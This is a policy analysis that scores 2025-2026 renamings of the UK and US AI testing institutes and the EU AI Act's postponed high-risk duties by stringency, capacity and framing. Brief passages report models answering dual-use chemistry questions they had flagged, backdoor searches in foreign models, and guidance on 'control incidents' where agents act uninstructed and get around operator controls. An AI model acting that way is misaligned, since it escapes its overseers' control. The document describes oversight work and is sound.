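The first renamings changed little of what either institute did. The UK institute has continued to test models and publish since it dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025. The US institute dropped the word in June 2025 and kept its budget, core tasks and existing projects. A year later, the Trump administration stopped the US institute's public reports on leading models, and the institute's director resigned. Both events came before the institute was renamed again in autumn 2026, so a coder who dated them by either name change would get the timing wrong.

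Both bodies are government offices that test advanced AI models, and neither can make a company do anything. Changes to either one affect few rules, so these events belong mostly in the entries for framing and capacity.

### How the two governments explained the new names

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias and freedom of speech unless it had done little on them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said security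 had been its focus from the start.

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The Biden-era institute aimed to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The new task list kept the testing, the voluntary standards and the voluntary agreements with companies, but narrowed the risks to national security threats from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also added work on foreign AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology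 abroad.

At the time, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". The framing entry is still minus 1 because Lutnick presented the change as a move away from limits on innovators.

The UK also gets minus 1 for framing, though this score is arguable. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon is both a safety and a security problem, and the government still named that risk as a reason for having the institute. The change was at the edge of the mission, which no longer includes bias. A coder who cares mainly about catastrophic risks could enter 0.

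### What carried on

The best evidence of continuity in the US is a project that began before either institute was renamed. In February 2025 the US institute announced a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, a benchmark called DualChem that was published on 28 October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. According to Scale, the government chose chemistry.

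Other work also continued after the renaming. The centre held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and NIST (2026) published the findings in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. The US and UK institutes had tested models together before release when they had their old names, and NIST's list of news shows another joint exercise under the new names. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* appeared in July 2026.

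In 2026 the centre also added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the testing agreements the original institute had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements allow tests before release, assessments after release, and targeted research. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives.

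These agreements are the only part of the case that affects stringency. Each is a voluntary arrangement with a weight of 0.25, so the three new ones add 0.75. The levels calculated for Biden's order exclude them because companies made them directly with the institute. A coder who splits each agreement into its three activities would get 2.25 instead, which is more than the 2.0 lost when Trump rescinded Biden's order. The agreements also overlap with the June 2026 order on voluntary access, so a series that includes both may count the same access twice.

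Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three agreements and gave no explanation. The removal does not show that the agreements ended, so their weight stays the same.

The UK institute appears to have kept working on safety after February 2025. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested since 2023. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the US centre.

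### What the US centre lost in 2026

The emphasis of the American work had shifted by then. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre in slides of 27 March for its advisory committee. The first two were the spread of AI through the US economy and the adoption of American AI abroad. The others were competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The assessments of individual models that NIST lists from this period cover Chinese models, first several from DeepSeek, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then GLM-5.2 from Z.ai.

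In April 2026 the US centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down after about three months, and his resignation was confirmed on Monday 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The post has had no permanent holder since. The UK institute has also had an interim director, who took over in September 2025 and had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so having an interim head is by itself little evidence of how well an office works.

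The bigger loss was the centre's ability to publish. On 10 June 2026, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading AI models. This counts as minus 1 for capacity. The centre has no legal power over companies, and, as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to it. Publishing its findings is one of the few ways it can put pressure on anyone.

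It is less clear how complete the halt was. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, six days after Hsiao's article, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the centre's assessment of it. The instruction may have covered only American models, officials may have made an exception, or the assessment may already have been under way. According to two people whom Transformer interviewed, the centre kept testing leading models throughout, so only the publication of results stopped.

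The US centre's budget did not change when it was renamed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, including fiscal 2024, when it was still Biden's AI Safety Institute. A coder enters 0 for change in funding in every year, although the same sum has to pay for more work as the number of models grows, which comes close to dismantling the centre by default.

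### A bill to fix the centre in law

The Commerce Department created the US centre on its own authority, so a secretary can rename or close it without asking Congress. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would change that. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its 2025 initials.

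Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and another to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", since the experts it needs can earn far more at companies.

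None of this enters the series yet, because a committee vote is only a proposal and an authorisation provides no money without a separate appropriation. The bill must also pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million, so the change of majority need not hurt the centre.

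### "Super Intelligence" for "AI"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order that tells the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order's stated reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, is that official language should reflect "the limitless opportunities" the technology creates. Agencies must comply to the maximum extent the law permits. The order covers official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so laws keep the old terms. If Congress passed the House bill as drafted, the centre's own documents would use "SI" even though the statute used "AI".

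The term is awkward because researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. For now, the order gives SI the same meaning that federal law gives AI, and it does not claim that superintelligent systems exist.

The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about the same time. The exact date of the change is uncertain, but the name was in use by 12 October, so the entry's date range is 29 September to 12 October.

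Little else changed. Before the autumn, a Purdue University partner page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, described the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". NIST's current page has the same sentence but with "commercial SI systems", and its list of tasks matches the one from June 2025. The framing entry for this renaming is therefore 0, though someone who gives more weight to the order's language about limitless opportunities could argue for minus 1.

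The new vocabulary has also been applied to earlier events. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, discusses how to respond when AI systems fail or come under attack. The published account of the workshop, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes it as a workshop on SI incidents. A coder who lists the two documents by title could record one workshop as two events.

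From October 2026, a dataset that finds policies by searching for "artificial intelligence" will miss many American agency documents, and its count will drop even if agencies write as much as before. Searching for both terms fixes this. Each body should also have a permanent identifier in the data, because the American one has had three names in three years and may get a fourth.

One part of the order could affect stringency later. According to Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence. If agencies adopt a definition that covers only the most powerful systems and apply it to their existing rules, those rules will cover fewer systems, which would be a real loosening.

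### What the Associated Press found

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026), the fullest account of the centre since its second renaming, reports that it has no permanent leader and that the head of NIST is also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Some staff have left. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK institute's.

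Two former officials told AP anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raises a question about the centre's independence. Their account fits a CNA story from 12 October, which cited the technology news site The Information. It described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months earlier, around April. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

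Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding of its US counterpart, a lower ratio than AP's. If the American figure is $10 million in both cases, the UK spends about $80 million by AP's ratio and a little under $60 million by Transformer's. The two may use different budget years or exchange rates. Either way, the House bill's $20 million would narrow the gap but not close it. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times the staff.

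The claim that publication has stopped is too broad if it covers all the centre's output. On 16 October the centre and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government. Its central concept is very close to what people meant by AI safety in 2023: the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's controls.

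That guidance gets plus 1 for framing, as the White House accord did. It adds nothing to stringency, because no company has agreed to follow it. AP's finding is accurate only about the centre's own verdicts on leading models, which no longer appear. General advice still comes out, as do tests published by partners such as Scale.

### The international network

The institutes' international network is a third, simpler case. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members including the US, the UK and the EU. By early 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST used that name when it reported that the network had published key practices and open questions for measuring AI. The new name describes a method rather than a purpose, so framing is minus 1. The network still produces joint technical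 work. It has no powers over its members, so renaming it could remove little capacity. Without figures on money or staff, the capacity entry stays blank.

### Framing and capacity, scored separately

In the table, a permanent head's departure counts as minus 1 for capacity, and the next permanent appointment counts as plus 1. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025, four months before its first renaming.

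| Date | Event | Framing | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | First US director leaves | 0 | −1 |
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute takes "Security" name | −1 | Blank |
| 3 June 2025 | US institute becomes Center for AI Standards and Innovation | −1 | 0 |
| By early 2026 | International network drops "Safety" | −1 | Blank |
| April 2026 | US centre gets a director, loses him, gets another | 0 | +1 |
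| By 10 June 2026 | US centre told to stop reports on leading models | 0 | −1 |
| 20 July 2026 | US director's resignation confirmed | 0 | −1 |
| 29 September to 12 October 2026 | US centre takes "Super Intelligence" name | 0 | 0 |
| 16 October 2026 | US guidance on control incidents | +1 | 0 |
| October to November 2026 | US officials asked to report to the White House | 0 | Blank |

The UK's capacity entry is blank because a press release announcing a new team is not evidence of new staff or money. The same standard applied to Trump's Super Intelligence Force. A large cut is unlikely, since the UK institute was several times the size of its American counterpart in 2026.

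The entry for reporting to the White House is blank for a different reason. The codebook has no separate category for independence, which counts as capacity only if it affects whether the centre can do its job. The arrangement is also informal, the sources are anonymous, and moving three senior people could either leave a small office short of staff or give it better access. A note beside the blank should record this.

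The US centre's capacity score fell once before the first renaming and twice about a year after it, but no fall coincided with either renaming. The framing score ended where it started because the October guidance cancels the June 2025 entry, while the capacity score ended two points lower. The two scores moved in opposite directions during 2026, as the government talked more about control over AI and published less about the models it tested.

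### Three ways to read the names

The renamings may have been cosmetic, as Bauer and Knill's idea of symbolic action predicts, and most of the evidence fits this reading. The second American renaming replaced a word in the mission statement. The UK institute dropped two topics and kept the rest. The Scale project continued through two renamings, and the number of testing agreements grew.

The reading fits the first American renaming less well. Stanciuc calls that change "more than cosmetic", and the centre's focus areas and published assessments shifted towards adoption and Chinese models. But the same Commerce Secretary would have set the priorities under the old name, so the renaming is better understood as an announcement of the new priorities than as their cause.

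A second reading is that a new name is an early warning of cuts. In the US, the halt on reports came about twelve months after the first renaming and Fall's resignation about thirteen, so a coder watching for cuts would have been right to keep looking. The UK is a counterexample, with no reported cut of that kind in the almost 22 months since its renaming. The second US renaming came after the losses, so it cannot have been a warning of them.

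The American losses also have more immediate explanations. The dispute with Anthropic helps explain why Burns left, and Hsiao links the halt on reports to a wider shift toward treating AI testing as a national security matter. The small budget predates Trump. As a warning sign, renaming was right for the US and wrong for the UK, a record that can't be distinguished from chance.

The third reading is that a centre close to the White House will grow stronger. Some people told AP that it could gain prominence and perhaps funding. A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made. This reading has some support. Transformer found that the centre had little part in the government's 2026 decisions to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and to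 delay the release of GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before the company had to take it offline. If its findings arrive too late or reach the wrong people, the centre could do more from inside the White House.

The UK case gives this some support. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than the American centre has. But the institute also had money, staff and the freedom to publish, so its experience cannot show what access does for an office that lacks all three.

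The American record so far suggests the opposite. If Lutnick did bring in the two White House officials around April, their involvement did not prevent the removal of one director, the resignation of another or the halt on reports in the following months, nor did the institute get more money. Their involvement may not have caused any of this. Critics told AP that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. In November, Cairncross's office, one of the two involved, refused to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, although the administration had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

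Moving the officials resembles arena shifting, except that the policy stays within one level of government and only the people in charge change. A coder can judge whether the move weakens or strengthens the centre by checking its next appropriation, whether it gets a permanent director, and whether it again publishes an assessment of an American model. If its budget grew but it published no such assessment, the centre would have more capacity to advise the president, but the public would still have to rely on the companies and the UK institute to learn what the models can do.

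## Did postponing the EU AI Act's obligations lower stringency?

Postponing the obligations lowered stringency for two years, mainly for companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or medicine. From August 2026 to August 2028, the EU requires less of them than the original AI Act would have, and nearly all the postponed duties are due to apply after that. The law that moved the dates also permanently loosened a few rules and added two bans, so the number of rules went up. The delay could have permanent effects, because a product that reaches the market before the new dates may never have to meet the duties.

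### Eight months from proposal to law

The AI Act's duties were due to start in four steps. Bans on certain practices and a duty to train staff in AI literacy came first, on 2 February 2025. Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, followed on 2 August 2025. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, when transparency rules and the duties on "stand-alone" high-risk systems would begin. Stand-alone systems are those with a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or policing. High-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, had until 2 August 2027.

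On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this timetable in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of a larger package that would also amend data protection and cybersecurity law. The rest of the package is still under negotiation. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split off the AI part and passed it quickly so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived.

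Legislators nearly missed the deadline for postponing the stand-alone duties. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports, they were still arguing over the list of products. They reached a provisional agreement in early May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone duties were due. Because the postponement took effect before those duties did, the line for rules in application has no dip.

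### Counting what moved

Each binding duty on companies has a weight of 1 in the codebook. Coding the full high-risk chapter would produce dozens of provisions, including duties on importers, distributors and the organisations that use the systems. This count includes only the eight main duties of the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give instructions to users, allow human oversight, make the system accurate and secure, and run a quality management system.

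The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones these eight duties separately for each of the two groups of systems. It also splits the duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months to comply, while newer ones had to comply immediately. That duty therefore counts as two in both the old and new versions of the Act.

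| Duties on companies | Number | Original start | Start now | Duty-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in the 2024 Act | 8 | 2 February 2025 | Same | 0 |
| AI literacy of staff | 1 | 2 February 2025 | Same, but softer | 0 |
| Providers of general-purpose models | 3 | 2 August 2025 | Same | 0 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes | 2 | 2 August 2026 | Same | 0 |
| Marking AI-generated content, newer systems | 1 | 2 August 2026 | Same | 0 |
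| Marking AI-generated content, older systems | 1 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 |
| Main high-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 8 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 128 |
| Main high-risk duties, systems in products | 8 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 96 |
| New bans | 2 | None | 2 December 2026 | 0 |

The eight stand-alone duties moved by 16 months and the eight product duties by 12, which gives 8 × 16 = 128 and 8 × 12 = 96 duty-months. The 4-month marking delay brings the total to 228. A coder who treats each block of eight duties as a single provision gets 16 + 12 + 4 = 32. Both counts use the same dates, so the gap opens and closes in the same months, but the total should always appear with its counting rule.

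Regulation 2026/1744 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the high-risk chapter, including the Section 1 rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it probably binds almost nobody yet, because no system can be high-risk until the classification rules apply. Counting incident reporting as postponed would add another 16 + 12 = 28 duty-months.

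### What the three series display

| From | Rules enacted | Rules in application | Same rules on the old dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 27 July 2026 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 August 2026 | 34 | 15 | 24 | −9 |
| 2 December 2026 | 34 | 18 | 26 | −8 |
| 2 August 2027 | 34 | 18 | 34 | −16 |
| 2 December 2027 | 34 | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| 2 August 2028 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 0 |

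The line for rules enacted rises by 2 on the day the postponement becomes law, because the same act contains the new bans. The line for rules in application rises in August 2026 and again in December. Anyone who plotted only these two lines would conclude that the EU tightened its AI rules throughout 2026.

Of the three measures, only the gap against the earlier schedule falls. It is widest from August to November 2027, when both groups of high-risk duties would have applied but neither does, leaving companies with 18 of the 34 duties. The new bans count on both sides of the gap because they had no earlier start date. A coder who instead compares the whole amending act with the 2024 Act as adopted gets a difference of minus 14 in those months, ending at plus 2 in August 2028.

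These figures assume that the duties themselves stayed the same, and in a few places they did not.

### Changes with no end date

The change to the AI literacy duty is the clearest permanent loosening, and it affects a rule that already applied. From February 2025, providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems in their work) had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the new article says they need not guarantee any particular level. Because the duty now requires effort rather than a result, the change enters the series as a decrease of unspecified size.

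Secondary sources are unreliable on this point. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, the amendments did not roll back anything already in force. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a lawyers' briefing dated 12 November, still described the old version of the duty more than three months after it changed. A coder relying on either source would have missed the loosening.

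The second change is to the definition of "safety component". An AI system in a lift or a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component of that product and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The new text excludes AI used only for things like convenience, user assistance or better performance, as long as a failure would not endanger anyone. The definition would normally exclude software that shortens the wait for a lift, but it would cover software that stops the doors closing on a passenger. Legislators presented this as a clarification, but they also wrote that the old definition risked covering more systems than it should. White & Case expects the change to give some companies grounds for treating their systems as not high-risk. The change therefore counts as a minus, again without a number, and its size may stay unknown because no authority ever applied the old definition.

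Machinery is harder to code. The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the duties for other products. If the Commission meets that deadline, the duties will have moved from one law to another and the entry is 0. If it misses the deadline, machine makers won't have duties that lift makers have to meet, and the entry is a minus dated 2 August 2028.

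A similar question applies to other products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where companies may skip AI Act duties because another EU product law already protects people at least as well. The amended Act forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection. Whether the Commission complies will be clear only from the text of the acts it adopts.

Smaller companies also got permanent relief. Small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps" that have just outgrown that category, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can simplify parts of their quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before. For most breaches, a small mid-cap's maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a share of its turnover. These firms still have to meet most of the underlying requirements,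 as White & Case points out, so the relief is probably worth less to them than the extra time.

### New bans and a stronger AI Office

The two new bans cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, and realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and Parliament each added a version to their negotiating texts in March 2026.

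A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce it. The bans started to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

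The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists the two bans together as the ninth prohibited practice, so a coder who follows it would add 1 instead of 2. The bans have little to do with catastrophic risks, but they belong in the series because they are provisions of a listed measure.

Implementation capacity rose as well. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from its corporate group. One office will therefore usually supervise both a company's model and the chatbot it builds on that model. The AI Office also takes over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products.

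For these systems, the Office can enter business premises, examine records, order companies to explain how a system works, and impose fines. It can also impose a daily penalty on a company of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover until it complies. This counts as plus 1 for powers, dated 27 July 2026.

Staff is a separate entry and stays blank. The amended Act requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount is decided in the budget.

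### General-purpose models kept their dates

The postponement did not affect the companies that build the most powerful models. Providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026, as the 2024 Act had scheduled, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The table includes these three duties but omits the extra ones for the most capable models. Including those would raise the actual line and the line based on the old dates equally, so the gap between them would not change.

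The fining power is another plus 1 for capacity, with a note that the EU decided on it in 2024.

One small change did affect these models. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The Commission used to be able to formally approve such a code through a binding act, but now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This change scores 0 because legislators argued that the codes have little legal force anyway, and companies can still rely on one that the Commission has found adequate.

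A coder who listed only rules on advanced models would therefore record no reversal in the EU in 2026. Almost all of the 228 duty-months come from rules on how companies use AI in areas like hiring, credit and medical devices. Those rules are about safety in the AI Act's sense, which includes protection from discrimination and faulty products, but they have little to do with the risks that the American and British institutes test for.

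### The reason given, and replies to it

Legislators said they delayed the obligations because the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities meant to supervise those systems were late.

Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, a provider must make its system suitably accurate, and a harmonised standard would specify how to test that. A company that follows the published standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law requires and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. The European Parliament and Council concluded that this would raise costs too much to justify keeping the old date.

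The evidence on national authorities fits their account. Andres Ojaver, a data privacy consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), said in October that member states were still setting up their supervisors. Germany had its framework in place by mid-November. On this reading, the delay reflected an existing lack of capacity.

Critics fault the decision for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. She objects that the requirements will return almost unchanged, and the series supports this, since the gap closes in August 2028. White & Case likewise tells its clients that the delay does not materially reduce the work they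 have to do.

People who want strict rules can object that late standards explain only part of the delay. A company can keep logs or appoint someone to oversee a system before a standard exists, even if the standard would later specify how detailed the logs should be. The EU could have kept those duties on schedule and postponed the rest. The objection has some force, though a partial start would have left companies sorting out which linked duties applied to them. The new dates also do not depend on when the standards appear, as Legal 500 notes. If the standards are ready in early 2027, companies will still have until December.

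The language used to defend the delay gets a separate framing score. The Commission presented its proposal as simplification, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the aim as lighter burdens and a more competitive EU. This framing scores minus 1 on 19 November 2025. It is a mild case because legislators also promised to keep the existing level of protection. The new bans, which legislators justified by the severe harm such systems cause, add 1 in March 2026.

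### When a delay becomes a cut

The postponement can permanently exempt some systems from the AI Act's high-risk duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act had the same exemption, but the cutoff for stand-alone systems is now 16 months later, so those that companies launch in the extra months can also qualify.

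Suppose a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants in March 2027. Under the old timetable, all eight duties would have applied from the first sale. Now none apply until December, and if the company doesn't change the design, none apply after that either. If it sells the same program until March 2032, it will have gone 60 months without the duties, but the 128 duty-months in the table cover only the first nine.

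Legislators also clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff, it can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the duties. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though it is hard to guess how many will. Developers update AI software often, and a significant redesign ends the exemption, so it is most useful for systems that rarely change, such as software built into long-lived equipment. Large customers may also insist on compliance even where the law doesn't require it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

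The exemption counts as a decrease in stringency, with no size assigned, dated 2 December 2027, when the duties begin for everyone else. Exempt companies probably won't have to register their systems as high-risk, so researchers would need market surveys or procurement records to estimate how many there are.

The other warning sign would be a second delay. Moving the stand-alone duties by another year would add 8 × 12 = 96 duty-months, measured against the 2027 date. A coder should check that any reported second delay is new. The Legal 500 briefing on HR says that the EU has "once again postponed" the deadlines, but it is describing Regulation 2026/1744, the first delay, so a coder who searched for such phrases would record the same event twice.

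The line for rules enacted would stay at 34 even if legislators kept postponing the duties a year at a time and the duties never bound anyone. No formula can determine when repeated delays amount to a repeal, but the case for treating them as one would be strong if the EU postponed the duties again after the standards were ready, since the original reason for the delay would be gone.

The amended Act sets several deadlines before then, and a missed one would be an early sign of trouble.

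| Date | What should have happened | What a coder enters if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | The Commission has published guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law | A note only, because late guidance changes no duty |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission has specified which duties other product laws can replace | A note only, because the duties stay in full until it does |
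| 2 December 2027 | The duties on stand-alone systems apply | More duty-months, or a repeal |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties on systems in products apply, and so do the new requirements for machinery | More duty-months, and a minus for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities comply, including older ones | A check on enforcement, because the duty itself would still apply |

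## What does the combined series show, and would other coders get the same result?

Together, the three cases show a drop in early 2025 and a partial recovery in 2026, but the size of the recovery depends on choices that careful coders could make differently. American stringency fell by 2.0 points in January 2025. By 4 December 2026 it was 0.75 points below its level before the drop using the codebook's weights, and with other reasonable weights it ranged from 2.0 below to 0.5 above. Nobody has yet repeated the scoring independently. Studies of similar tasks suggest that a second coder would usually agree about outright repeals and often disagree about smaller changes.

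### The events on one timeline

The table is an illustration that applies the codebook once, with one set of weights. Numbers under "stringency" are changes in the weight of rules on the books. "Minus" means a loosening with no size assigned, and "blank" means the facts are not available.

| Date | Event | Stringency | Capacity | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | US: Trump rescinds Biden's order | −2.0 | −1 | 0 |
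| January 2025 | US: proposed reporting rule loses its basis | Minus | 0 | 0 |
| 23 January 2025 | US: new order on AI dominance | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| February 2025 | US: institute's first director leaves | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 14 February 2025 | UK: institute renamed | 0 | Blank | −1 |
| 3 April 2025 | US: budget office replaces its AI memos | Minus, and 6 duty-months | 0 | 0 |
| 3 June 2025 | US: institute renamed | 0 | 0 | −1 |
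| 19 November 2025 | EU: Commission proposes the delay | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| By early 2026 | International network renamed | 0 | Blank | −1 |
| March 2026 | EU: legislators add new bans to their drafts | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| April 2026 | US: centre gets a director, loses him, gets another | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| By May 2026 | US: three new testing agreements | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 June 2026 | US: order on voluntary access | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
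| By 10 June 2026 | US: centre told to stop reports on leading models | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 20 July 2026 | US: centre's director resigns | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 27 July 2026 | EU: delay and new bans become law | +2, minus, and 228 duty-months | +1 | 0 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: power to fine model providers starts | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 29 September 2026 | US: six companies sign the accord | +1.0 | 0 | +1 |
| 29 September to 12 October 2026 | US: centre renamed again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
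| October 2026 | US: Super Intelligence Force | 0 | Blank | 0 |
| 16 October 2026 | US: guidance on control incidents | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| October to November 2026 | US: centre's officials asked to report to the White House | 0 | Blank | 0 |

The columns should only be added up within one jurisdiction. The United States has six stringency entries, three down and three up, and five capacity entries, four down and one up. In the EU, one law accounts for nearly all the entries, and capacity rose twice. The UK has one scored entry, a name change.

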